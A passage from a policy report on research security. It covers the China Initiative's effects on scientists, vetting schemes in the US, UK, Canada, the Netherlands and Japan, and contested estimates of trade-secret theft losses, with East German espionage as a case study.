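*T* is the average output of the scientists with Chinese co-authors and *C* is the average for the others, both in logarithms. Citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them. They fell by 0.96 for the scientists with Chinese co-authors and by 0.87 for the rest, and the difference of 0.09 is a relative loss of roughly 9%. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.5%. The number of papers that scientists with Chinese co-authors had in PubMed, a database of medical research, fell by only 2.1%, so they published nearly as much as before but their papers had less influence.

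The estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. China's long pandemic closures could have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more, but the gap had already begun to appear in 2019. The loss was also larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on work with China. The publicly known investigations involved 214 scientists, so only a small share of the affected group can have been targets. In interviews, several scientists said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese colleagues.

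In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used online CVs from about 129,000 doctoral students and a large database of scientific papers to study students and researchers of Chinese descent, whom they identified by their names. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students were 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States and 4% less likely to stay after finishing one there. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive.

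These changes began about two years before the China Initiative, so the programme cannot have caused all of them. Flynn and colleagues attribute them mainly to a general sense of hostility. Even researchers without professional ties to China were affected, and applications and enrolment fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. Ending the prosecution programme might therefore not bring the students back.

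Surveys measure the fear more directly but less reliably. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. The survey was voluntary and was run on behalf of a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the harm, because of the sample and because respondents may have wanted to give sympathetic answers.

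Far fewer scientists left than considered leaving. Lo reports, in *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*, that at least 1,400 ethnic Chinese scientists moved from American to Chinese institutions in one year. Such moves had been increasing for years as China spent more on science, but Xie and colleagues found that the increase sped up after 2018.

### Who lost more

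A supporter of the asymmetry argument might accept these costs if China lost more. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing researchers in China who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. After 2018, those with American partners lost about 6% of their yearly citations and published about 9% fewer papers in top journals. Their new co-authors were weaker than the ones they had lost.

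The loss per affected researcher was similar in the two countries, but China had more affected researchers. In 2018, about 146,000 Chinese researchers were working with Americans, and 99,000 Americans were working with Chinese researchers. China's output kept rising, but Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that without these losses it would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000.

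This partly supports the asymmetry argument, since cutting ties did slow the rival. But the same data contradict the idea that the United States gets little in return. About half of China's papers in top journals had an author with a current or past American affiliation, and about a third of American papers in those journals had an author with a Chinese affiliation. The exchange was unequal, but the United States had a lot to lose from ending it.

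Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China who had relied on American papers lost little or no output. Aghion's results may differ because reading American research is not the same as working with Americans. The papers remained available after 2018, but reading them was no substitute for an American co-author. If this explanation is right, Corson's panel was right to worry more about participation in projects than about publication, and a government that wanted to slow a rival would gain little by censoring journals.

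These studies all measured papers and citations, and none measured how many secrets the crackdown protected. They can therefore show some of the harm the crackdown did, but not whether its benefits outweighed that harm.

### Disclosure rules and attempts to revive the programme

Current American rules follow JASON's approach more closely than the China Initiative did. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, directed funding agencies to standardise what applicants must disclose, including foreign jobs, funding and talent-programme contracts. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run research-security programmes, covering areas such as cybersecurity, foreign travel and staff training. The NSF had already clarified that applicants must disclose all their current and pending research support, according to the American Institute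 of Physics. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further and barred members of what it calls malign foreign talent programmes from federally funded research projects.

With clear forms, Hu would have known whether to list the Beijing contract, and prosecutors would have had better evidence of intent if he had still left it out. Disclosure also lets a funding agency refuse a grant or ask for changes without accusing anyone of a crime. It does little to stop someone who is prepared to lie, and it adds paperwork for everyone else.

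The European Union's governments adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024. It calls on universities to judge each partnership by the sensitivity of the work and the nature of the partner, without naming countries. This avoids treating nationality as a risk, but it leaves universities to find out whether a foreign laboratory has military links, and small universities are poorly equipped to do so. The recommendation therefore also calls on governments to set up advice centres.

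Some American politicians want to revive the China Initiative. The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2024 to re-create it under another name, but the Senate did not act on the bill. In 2025 members of the House tried again through the bill that funds the Justice Department.

Prosecutors can investigate academics without a named programme. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, told an online panel that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and border stops, according to *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026). Fisher gave no figures, and as a defence lawyer he sees the people under suspicion. He said most of the investigations had not led to charges, but that may not reassure many scientists,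 since investigation was the most common fear in Xie and colleagues' survey.

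## Vetting researchers, students and staff

By the time prosecutors investigate an academic, any transfer of knowledge has already happened. Governments can also check people beforehand, when they apply for a visa, join a course or research project, get access to controlled technology through a job, or need classified information.

| Point | Example | Who decides | What they look at | Time | After a refusal |
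| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visa | US Proclamation 10043 | A consular officer | Past and present ties to Chinese bodies that support the military | No fixed limit | No formal appeal |
| Course or project | UK Academic Technology Approval Scheme | The Foreign Office | Education, jobs, publications, funding and research plans | 98% within 30 working days | Appeal by email to the same team |
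| Controlled technology | US deemed-export licence | The Commerce Department, with other departments | The technology, the employer's safeguards and the worker's citizenship | 62 days on average for all export licences | The employer can appeal within the department |
| Classified information | US security clearance | A government agency | Finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and interviews | Usually months | Appeal within the government; courts rarely reconsider the merits |

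### The British certificate

Britain began the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) in 2007 to stop the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and later extended it to advanced conventional weapons. It applies to master's degrees, doctorates and research jobs in listed subjects. The foreign ministry's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, lists 38 countries whose citizens are exempt, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and every country in the European Economic Area. Citizens of China, India, Israel and Taiwan need a certificate.

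Applicants list their education, jobs, publications and funding, describe their research, and name two referees. Officials check these details against academic and official records and refuse anyone whose information they cannot confirm. A refused applicant can appeal to the team that made the decision, or wait 90 days and apply again for the same course.

In 2025 the scheme approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343 (about 4.5%), according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The refusal rate was 4% for students and 7% for researchers, perhaps because researchers tend to do more sensitive work. Applications have roughly doubled since 2017.

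Most ATAS decisions come on time. UK Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), a minister's written answer, reports that 670 of 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025 took longer than 30 working days. But even a decision within six weeks can come after term has started. In a debate published by UK Parliament (2026), the MP Wendy Chamberlain said that a tenth of the ATAS students at the University of St Andrews had their start dates affected. She also said that some waits lasted up to six months and that universities had lost recruits. She added that when her office rang the Foreign Office about a bereaved researcher's application, the person who answered did not know what ATAS was.

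The government said it does not publish ATAS refusals by nationality because the scheme is "country-agnostic", according to UK Parliament's *China* (2023). In another answer recorded by UK Parliament, it cited national security instead. The scheme exempts 38 nationalities, so it is not really country-agnostic, and without the figures nobody outside government can tell how heavily refusals fall on Chinese applicants. Britain approved more than 99% of study visa applications from China in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *International master's students on the up but visa refusals rise* (2026), but that rate is little guide to ATAS refusals because most students refused under the scheme cannot go on to apply for a visa.

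The scheme has large gaps if the aim is to protect trade secrets. It covers only employers that are licensed to sponsor students, so it excludes most chip designers and AI companies. Holders of a Global Talent visa, which is for leaders in their field, can take research jobs without a certificate, as can a Chinese-born scientist who has become a Canadian citizen.

### American visas

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 on 29 May 2020. It bars Chinese nationals from coming to the United States for graduate study or research if they have ever studied at, worked for or done research for a Chinese body that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The ban also applies if such a body currently funds them. Undergraduates are exempt. The White House said the aim was to stop China from using graduate students to steal technology.

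By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas, according to Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, about a fifth of new Chinese students in American graduate programmes in science and engineering. Zhu's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (2021) reported the estimate in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

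The proclamation does not name the bodies it covers, so applicants cannot be sure whether they are eligible. It may also be getting broader. In June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, an analysis by the law firm Law and Border, warns that ties to these companies may now lead to a refusal, although some have few or no military contracts. An engineer who once worked on Alibaba's shopping site could be refused a visa under a rule about China's military.

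In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio went much further and promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those "studying in critical fields". WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will ‘aggressively’ revoke visas for many Chinese students* noted that this could affect many of the roughly 280,000 in the country. Three months later Trump said he would admit 600,000 Chinese students.

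### Controlled technology at work

If an American chipmaker shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its Texas factory, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The company may first need a licence from the Commerce Department. The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines which country the technology counts as exported to. The rule does not apply to people with American permanent residence (a green card) or asylum, to published information, or to the results of fundamental research.

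The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues these licences, handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. These covered shipments of goods as well as deemed exports. The average wait of 62 days is tolerable for a shipment but awkward for a new employee who cannot start the project they were hired for.

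Deemed-export rules, like South Korea's and Taiwan's lists of protected technology, fit chips better than AI. Most algorithmic insights have never been on a control list. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, but the bureau announced that May that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Even for chips, the US government exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements when it restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China in 2022 and 2023, so American chipmakers did not have to remove Chinese engineers from their teams.

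### Canada's named institutions

Canada screens researchers through federal grants. Since May 2024 its federal funding agencies have refused to fund work in listed sensitive areas, including AI and microelectronics, if anyone on the project is affiliated with or funded by one of about 100 named institutions. Most are in China, and the rest are in Russia and Iran. The main researchers sign a statement that they have no such ties.

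The Canadian policy avoids two problems with the American proclamation. Researchers can look up the list before they apply, and they can become eligible by ending the affiliation, whereas a degree from the wrong university counts against a visa applicant for life. The Canadian policy applies regardless of nationality. But it is easier to get around, since someone who spent ten years at a Chinese military university can join a project after resigning. It also does not cover company-funded research.

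### The Dutch bill

The Netherlands tried to design a broader scheme. In April 2025 its government published the *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, a bill to screen researchers, students and technical staff before they could work with sensitive technology. The fields included AI and microchips, according to Security Management's *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*. Justis, a justice ministry agency, would have made the decisions. Rejected applicants could have appealed only once, to the country's highest administrative court, according to the Raad voor de rechtspraak's *Advies concept wetsvoorstel screening kennisveiligheid* (2025).

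The Dutch government expected to screen about 8,000 people a year. Pascoe (2026) reported in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped* that it dropped the plan in June 2026. The education minister, Rianne Letschert, explained the decision in a letter to parliament, *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), and was unusually frank about how hard vetting is.

The governing parties had agreed to screen researchers and doctoral students from outside the European Union, but the government had already concluded that this was legally untenable. Universities would also have had to name their sensitive departments publicly, which would have given spies a list of targets. Letschert wanted the government to decide where to screen instead, but the people who understand both the technology and the security risk were too few and too scattered. Screening university staff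 would also achieve little if their partners in companies had access to the same technology unscreened, and it would probably cost much more than planned.

Letschert is now studying a narrower version, which might leave out students and cover fewer fields, according to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026). The study was still under way on 30 October, according to the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026). For now, universities have to do their own checks, for which they lack the expertise. Applicants can easily falsify their CVs, according to a RAND Europe report described in Bergshoeff's *Kennisveiligheid* (2026). Earlier Dutch research found that universities check passports more often than CVs and references. An applicant who hides a military affiliation would therefore have a good chance of getting through.

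### Security clearance

A clearance investigation is much more thorough. An American applicant fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses. Investigators then check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Some jobs also require a polygraph (lie-detector) test. The government keeps checking criminal and financial records for as long as the person holds the clearance.

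A US security clearance requires a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor with classified work, because clearances exist to protect the government's secrets and the government pays for the investigation. With rare exceptions, the holder must be a US citizen. A chipmaker can get clearances for engineers on a classified defence project, but not for engineers just because they know its best commercial process.

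Japan had no general clearance system for economic information until May 2025, when a law passed the year before took effect. The law covers information that the government holds about matters such as critical infrastructure and supply chains, and lets officials share it with approved companies. With the person's consent, the government checks seven areas, including links to espionage, criminal record, drinking, mental health and debts. It also asks for the nationality of close relatives. A clearance lasts up to ten years, and leaking the information is punishable by up to five years in prison. A person who fails can complain to the government, and the employer may not use the result for other purposes. The law does not cover a company's own trade secrets, so a Japanese toolmaker cannot use it to vet everyone who works on a new etching machine.

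### What companies can check themselves

In the United States, a private employer can verify an applicant's identity, degrees and previous jobs. With the applicant's written consent, it can also buy a report on their criminal and credit history, though some states restrict how it uses this information. Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants. A company has no access to intelligence files, so it cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has approached someone.

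A US employer may not turn people away because of where they were born, unless a law or presidential order sets a national-security requirement for the job. This can conflict with the deemed-export rule, which forces employers to ask about citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. Employers can reduce the risk by asking everyone the same questions and keeping the export check separate from the hiring decision. European companies have even less freedom in vetting, because data-protection law tightly limits their use of criminal records.

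### Clearance for AI laboratories

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards among the measures for the top two levels of insight security. They say companies may be unable to implement some of these measures without government help, and advise any company that expects to need them to start planning its personnel security now. Sella Nevo's proposal for government-owned AI facilities would make clearance easier to arrange, because the work would take place on government premises.

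In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration promised to work with developers against insider threats. The defence act passed that December directed the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI contractors that cover risks from their staff. Neither the plan nor the act required clearances for ordinary commercial research.

Congress could allow the government to vet volunteers in a few sensitive jobs, such as administering the servers that hold model weights. Companies would learn about some risks they cannot see now. But if these jobs required a clearance, the usual rule that only citizens can hold one would exclude many of the companies' staff. Judging foreign nationals individually would avoid this, though investigators would find it hard to verify someone's history in China. A clearance system would also give officials influence over whom a private company employs, and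 a researcher who lost a clearance might struggle to find work at any leading developer.

### Would it have stopped the known thieves?

Most vetting happens at the start of a course or job, but many thieves decide to steal years later. Jeon had spent 28 years at Samsung before CXMT recruited him. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and began uploading its files about three years later. His contact with the recruiter in China began after Google hired him, so a check at hiring could not have found the plan. Visa and nationality rules would not have applied to most of the engineers who betrayed Samsung and TSMC, because they were working in their own countries.

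Regular questions about contacts in Russia might have given ASML and NXP an earlier warning about the Russian engineer who passed on chipmaking information. Continuous checks for debts or undisclosed outside work are more likely to catch someone like Ding than a single check at hiring is, and they are closer to the monitoring that insider-risk teams already do. Even full clearance can fail to catch a spy. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

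The known cases are a biased sample, however. If a visa officer turned away a student who would have stolen a chip design, there was no theft to prosecute. Vetting may also lead intelligence services to drop some candidates before they apply. Court records therefore show that vetting misses many thieves, but they can't be used to estimate how many it stops.

### The cost in talent

The United States depends heavily on the people these schemes screen. MacroPolo, an American research group that studied China, examined researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, but a rule against Chinese researchers would probably remove a large part of the field.

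Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay there. CSET found that about 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in 2017. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. A country that refuses such a person usually loses a long-term resident, and a Chinese laboratory gains a researcher if that person stays in China.

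Refusing someone is worthwhile only if the chance that they would steal, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the value of their work to the country. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $1 million to the United States over a career, and a typical theft costs $100 million. The chance of theft would then have to exceed 1%, which means more than 40 future thieves among the roughly 4,000 students whom Proclamation 10043 might block in a year. By comparison, MIT Technology Review found 19 China Initiative cases with an economic-espionage or trade-secret charge in three years, and few of those defendants were students. Many thefts go undetected, and a single military secret could be worth far more than $100 million, so the rule might still be worthwhile. But that would require either that thefts be very costly or that officials can identify people who are much more likely to steal than average.

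People also stay away without being refused. New international enrolment at American universities fell 17% in the 2025–26 academic year, according to *Policy actions against international students* (2026) by the AAU, an association of leading research universities. The figure covers all nationalities and subjects, and the fall has several causes besides security screening, including travel bans and general hostility.

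### The case for narrow screening

Supporters of vetting can fairly reply that these arguments address a ban on Chinese researchers, which no country discussed here has adopted. ATAS approves more than 95% of the applications it decides. The proclamation exempts undergraduates and applies to people with particular ties, and CSET based its estimate on military universities and only 11 civilian ones. A student whom China's armed forces have paid to study radar chips abroad is far more likely than the average student to pass on what they learn, and may have no choice. Checking for such ties is more like checking a job applicant for a conflict of interest than judging people by ancestry. It may also protect other Chinese students, since a university that trusts the screening has less reason to suspect them.

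This is a good argument for screening people whom the military currently employs or pays. It is weaker for someone whose only tie to the military is a first degree from a university that does defence research. That person probably chose the university at 18, for its reputation or because of an exam score, and many American universities do defence research too. The proclamation also applies only to Chinese nationals, so it does not cover a Russian with equivalent military ties.

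A low refusal rate is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't count delays or people who never apply. A low rate also depends on governments keeping the criteria narrow. The Pentagon's list now includes some of China's largest private employers, and an AI engineer who has worked in China is quite likely to have worked for one of them.

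## How much is stolen and how much it helps the thief

A visa rule that keeps out thousands of students is easier to defend if theft costs the United States hundreds of billions of dollars a year than if it costs $2 billion. Researchers have published both figures, but the larger one is much better known. The IP Commission (2017), a private group led by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China, estimated that theft of intellectual property costs the country $225 billion to $600 billion a year.

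### Where $600 billion comes from

The commission added up three kinds of loss.

| Kind of loss | Low | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | An assumption that a fifth of these goods replaced a genuine sale |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1% of American GDP |
| Trade-secret theft | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1–3% of American GDP |
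| Total | $227 billion | $599 billion | |

Trade secrets make up about 80% of the lower total and 90% of the higher one. The rest has little to do with espionage. The commission left out patent infringement because it found no reliable figures. It counted theft by anyone, including theft between American companies, although people often quote the total as the cost of Chinese theft. A year later, in comments on tariffs against China, the IP Commission (2018) wrote that the loss "likely reaches $600 billion annually", which had been the top of its range.

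The estimate of 1–3% of GDP came from a report by CREATe, a non-profit group that advises companies on protecting their secrets, and the accounting firm PwC. CREATe's president presented it to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Pamela Passman* (Passman, 2014). Because companies often don't know what they have lost or don't want to say, CREATe and PwC looked at research spending and seven kinds of illicit activity rather than adding up thefts. Tax evasion, for example, came to 3.25% of American GDP, illegal drugs to 1.4%, and software piracy to 0.1% of world GDP. They concluded that trade-secret theft was probably on a similar scale, and said most of their figures lay between 1% and 3%. Only four of the eight did, and one of those was research spending, which is legal. The figures for other crimes, such as illegal drugs, also don't help anyone estimate how many process recipes thieves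 copy.

Repetition has made the number look better supported than it is. According to China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019), the White House later repeated CREATe's figure. Asia Economy's *'Security Negligence' Is a Bigger Problem Than Annual 50 Trillion Won Damage* attributes the 1–3% figure to the US Senate, apparently because Passman testified there.

*Quantifying trade secret theft* (Ciuriak and Ptashkina, 2021) points out that American courts award only about $100 million a year for trade-secret theft. If the true loss were $180 billion, owners would be recovering about 0.06% of it, which is hard to believe of companies that spend heavily on guarding their secrets. The paper suggests comparing trade secrets with shop stock, since owners protect both in proportion to their value. American retailers lose about 1.62% of their stock to theft and fraud. Applying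 that rate to the $128.75 billion that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019 gives an estimated loss of about $2 billion.

This figure covers only theft across borders, so it is not directly comparable with the commission's. It is also still a guess by analogy. Chipmakers do not normally license their newest process recipes, so the licence payments leave out much of what thieves most want. But the figure is roughly compatible with what owners have proved in court.

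Estimates for hacking alone vary almost as much. In 2015, an American counterintelligence official put the cost at $400 billion a year. *How Much Have the Chinese Actually Taken?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the cost of Chinese hacking at $20 billion to $30 billion a year and said the total might reach $600 billion over more than two decades. The IP Commission's upper estimate for a single year is also $600 billion.

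### Development cost is not the loss

Companies and prosecutors often value a stolen secret at what it cost to develop. But an owner whose recipe someone copies still has the recipe. What the owner loses is future profit:

$$L = \sum_{t} \frac{\pi^{0}_t - \pi^{1}_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here π⁰ is the owner's profit in year *t* if nobody had stolen the secret, π¹ is the profit after the theft, and *r* is the interest rate used to convert future money into today's.

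Suppose a chipmaker spends $1 billion developing a process that brings in $10 billion of sales a year, and 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales is profit. A thief who never gets the process working costs the chipmaker no sales. A thief who takes 5% of its sales for three years costs it $450 million, ignoring interest. If competition from the thief instead forces prices down by 10%, the chipmaker loses $1 billion every year. The loss can be far below or far above the development cost. When prices fall, the chipmaker's country loses less than the chipmaker does if some of the buyers are domestic, because those buyers pay less.

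Development cost is a better measure of what the thief saves, but it also overstates the savings if the thief has to spend years adapting the recipe. In *What's It Worth to Keep a Secret?*, Reid, Searle and Vishnubhakat found little consensus on how to value trade secrets in American criminal cases.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service uncovered 93 leaks between 2018 and 2022 and estimated the damage at 25 trillion won, based on research spending and projected sales, according to Asia Economy's *Repeated Leaks of Advanced Technology Must Be Prevented More Thoroughly*. Projected sales are not profit, and the technology's owner may still make many of those sales. 윤 reports that the authorities caught 92 attempted leaks between October 2003 and the end of 2006 and put the expected damage at nearly 95.9 trillion won, almost four times as much for about the same number of cases. Some of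 that was presumably the loss they thought they had prevented.

An NIS centre has also given a figure of more than 50 trillion won a year, ten times the annual average implied by the agency's own 25 trillion. Park, in *Technology Leakage Losses Near 60.4% of R&D Expenses*, reports a similar estimate of 56.2 trillion won a year, the average answer from 26 industrial-security experts surveyed by the Federation of Korean Industries. This figure reflects how serious the experts thought the problem was.

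Prosecutors had more evidence for their estimate that the leak to CXMT cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024. But Financial News' *'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future* (2025) says the figure reflects the fall in DRAM exports in a single year. Memory sales vary with demand, so the theft may not have caused the whole drop.

### What the case counts include

Cases can be counted without putting a price on them, but each organisation counts something different. CSIS lists publicly reported Chinese espionage against the United States. In South Korea, *삼성 반도체 기술이 중국으로"…산업기술 해외 유출 107건* (한, 2026) reports NIS figures that the trade ministry gave to a member of parliament, while Asia Economy's *Confidential Information Theft on the Rise* gives police figures. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) studies American court filings.

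| Count | Period | Number | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS | Since 2000 | 224 incidents | Chinese spying on the US, including military and political spying; leaves out smuggling, spying on American companies in China and more than 1,200 lawsuits |
| NIS | 2021–2025 | 107 cases | Leaks of industrial technology abroad that the agency detected |
| South Korean police | 2017–2021 | 593 cases | All trade-secret leaks; 45 involved industrial technology |
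| Taiwan's Investigation Bureau | Late 2020 to early 2025 | About 100 cases | Investigations of suspected illegal recruitment by Chinese companies |
| Kim | 1996–2020 | 190 cases, 276 defendants | Charges under the Economic Espionage Act |

Only 54% of the incidents on the CSIS list were attempts to get commercial technology. The list also includes people who were never convicted. In its entry for June 2006, for example, CSIS says that Lan Lee and Yufei Ge conspired to steal chip designs from TSMC and the American company NetLogic. In 2009 a jury acquitted the two men of some charges and could not agree on the others, which prosecutors later dropped. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) counted 274 cases, more than CSIS did, because it covered Chinese espionage worldwide.

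Forty of the 107 South Korean leaks involved semiconductors, and 31 involved national core technology, according to 서울신문's *中으로” 5년간 반도체 기술 40건 해외로 샜다…핵심 기술도 뚫려* (2026). Small and medium-sized companies had about twice as many leaks as large ones. The number of leaks has stayed near 20 a year despite heavier penalties. The penalties may not deter leaks, or the NIS may have only enough staff to uncover about 20 cases a year.

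### Thefts nobody finds, and where investigators look

These counts all leave out thefts that nobody noticed or reported. An official at South Korea's patent office made this point about the NIS figures in Asia Economy's *Semiconductors, Core to Technology Security... Mountains of Challenges in Intellectual Property Protection*. Some cases are also dropped after being reported. KED Global's *South Korea vulnerable to tech spies undeterred by soft penalties* says prosecutors did not charge some suspects because the companies had neglected to protect their secrets. The true number of thefts must be higher than the recorded number, but nobody knows by how much.

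Investigators also find more thieves where they look harder. Suppose two groups each commit 100 thefts, and investigators detect 30 of the first group's and 10 of the second's. The first group will seem to commit three-quarters of the thefts, though it commits only half. If investigators use those records to decide whom to watch, the gap in recorded thefts will grow.

Trends in known cases are hard to interpret because enforcement and reporting change too. Semiconductors accounted for 17 of 99 South Korean cases between 2017 and February 2022, and 40 of 107 between 2021 and 2025. Both thieves and investigators had good reason to focus more on chips in those years. CSIS warns that its own numbers may have risen after 2009 partly because the US government became more willing to name China. Its numbers also fell sharply after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to limit commercial spying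 by governments, then recovered within a year. This suggests that the Chinese government controlled some of the hacking, though American officials may also have made fewer accusations just after the agreement.

Studies of defendants by ancestry address the same problem. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* examined a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants, and found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as others. A larger study by Kim and the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, reported that defendants with Asian names received sentences twice as long as those with Western names, and that one in three accused Asian Americans may have been falsely accused (Committee of 100, 2021). Guo (2021) reported that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the Act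 and significantly less likely to be convicted.

One would expect that pattern if prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against Chinese suspects, but it doesn't prove that they did. A failed prosecution does not establish innocence, and names are only a rough guide to ancestry. When the alleged buyer is in China, the witnesses and records often are too, which makes the case harder to prove regardless of the defendant's ancestry. Federal sentencing rules also recommend longer sentences for taking a secret abroad. Comparing only cases with a foreign buyer would help separate these explanations from bias. The low conviction rate is still a reason not to use charges as a measure of who steals.

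CSIS says that nationality helps predict espionage but ethnicity does not, and that Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruits. Its evidence about nationality is weaker than it looks because it comes from detected cases in a country that watches Chinese nationals closely.

### What East Germany gained by spying

The best measurement of how much stolen know-how helps the thief comes from the files of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. The files cover everything the service's informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989, including thefts that nobody detected.

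Glitz and Meyersson matched the reports to sectors of industry and compared them with total factor productivity, which is the output a sector gets from a given amount of equipment and labour. A standard way to calculate it is

$$A = \frac{Y}{K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machinery, *L* is labour, and α reflects how much capital contributes. If two factories have the same machines and staff but one makes twice as much, its productivity is twice as high. The researchers tested whether East Germany's productivity gap with the West narrowed more in sectors where its spies had supplied more information.

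East Germany's industrial espionage narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany but left most of it in place. One study estimates that without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, summarizes an earlier version of the study and puts West German productivity at 3.6 times the East's. Without espionage, it would have been about 4.2 times.

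Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and it was larger in sectors already close to the Western level. Thousands of stolen files may therefore be worth less than a single good one, and a thief needs skilled people to use it. ITIF also reports that espionage raised productivity in electronics by 41%, and that the programme returned more than 500 times its €11 million cost. That figure for the cost almost certainly excludes what East German factories spent on using the information.

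The estimate may overstate how useful the spying was, because spies did not choose sectors at random and the government may have sent them after technologies it was also developing at home. The size of the effect also depends on the method. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, describing the working paper, reports that the gap would have been 9.5% bigger without spying, a smaller effect than in the published article. Ciuriak and Ptashkina treat the East German result as a ceiling for other countries, because the two Germanies had the rare combination of similar skills and very different technology. East Germany also could not legally buy much of what it stole. However, a hacker today can take far more than an informant could carry.

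East Germany's chip industry did much worse than one might expect from these productivity figures. Western export controls kept the country from buying advanced equipment, so its spies and smugglers obtained chips, documents and machines, and its engineers copied what they could. One of its main processors was a copy of the American Z80. In September 1988 the state company Carl Zeiss Jena gave the country's leader, Erich Honecker, a sample one-megabit memory chip, when Japanese companies were already selling such chips by the million. A year later the planning chief, Gerhard Schürer, told the leadership that East German microelectronics cost several times the international level to make and needed more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies.

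Both findings can be true, since an industry can gain a lot from espionage and still be far from competitive. Taking a chip apart shows how it was laid out but not how its makers got a good yield. By the time East Germany had a working copy, the original was years old. East Germany also had to make much of its own equipment for a small market. CXMT had an easier task because Samsung's engineers helped it and it could buy foreign machines.

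### Theft and China's progress

ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes Chinese economic espionage as an "elaborate espionage ecosystem" that combines hacking, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. On this view, counting individual cases misses the benefit of combining these methods, since hacked documents are more useful to a company that also employs someone who understands them. ITIF accepts that the movement of talent is legitimate and can be beneficial, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from theft.

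China's chipmakers have had a lot of help besides theft. The government has put more than $100 billion into advanced semiconductors in recent years, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). The foundry SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, who had led research at TSMC and worked for Samsung, and by 2022 it was making 7-nanometre chips with foreign machines it had bought legally. Even without Samsung's recipe, CXMT would not have started from nothing, because it had licensed patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. Some of the research is also original. In 2025 Samsung reportedly licensed patents from the Chinese memory maker YMTC for a way of bonding wafers together.

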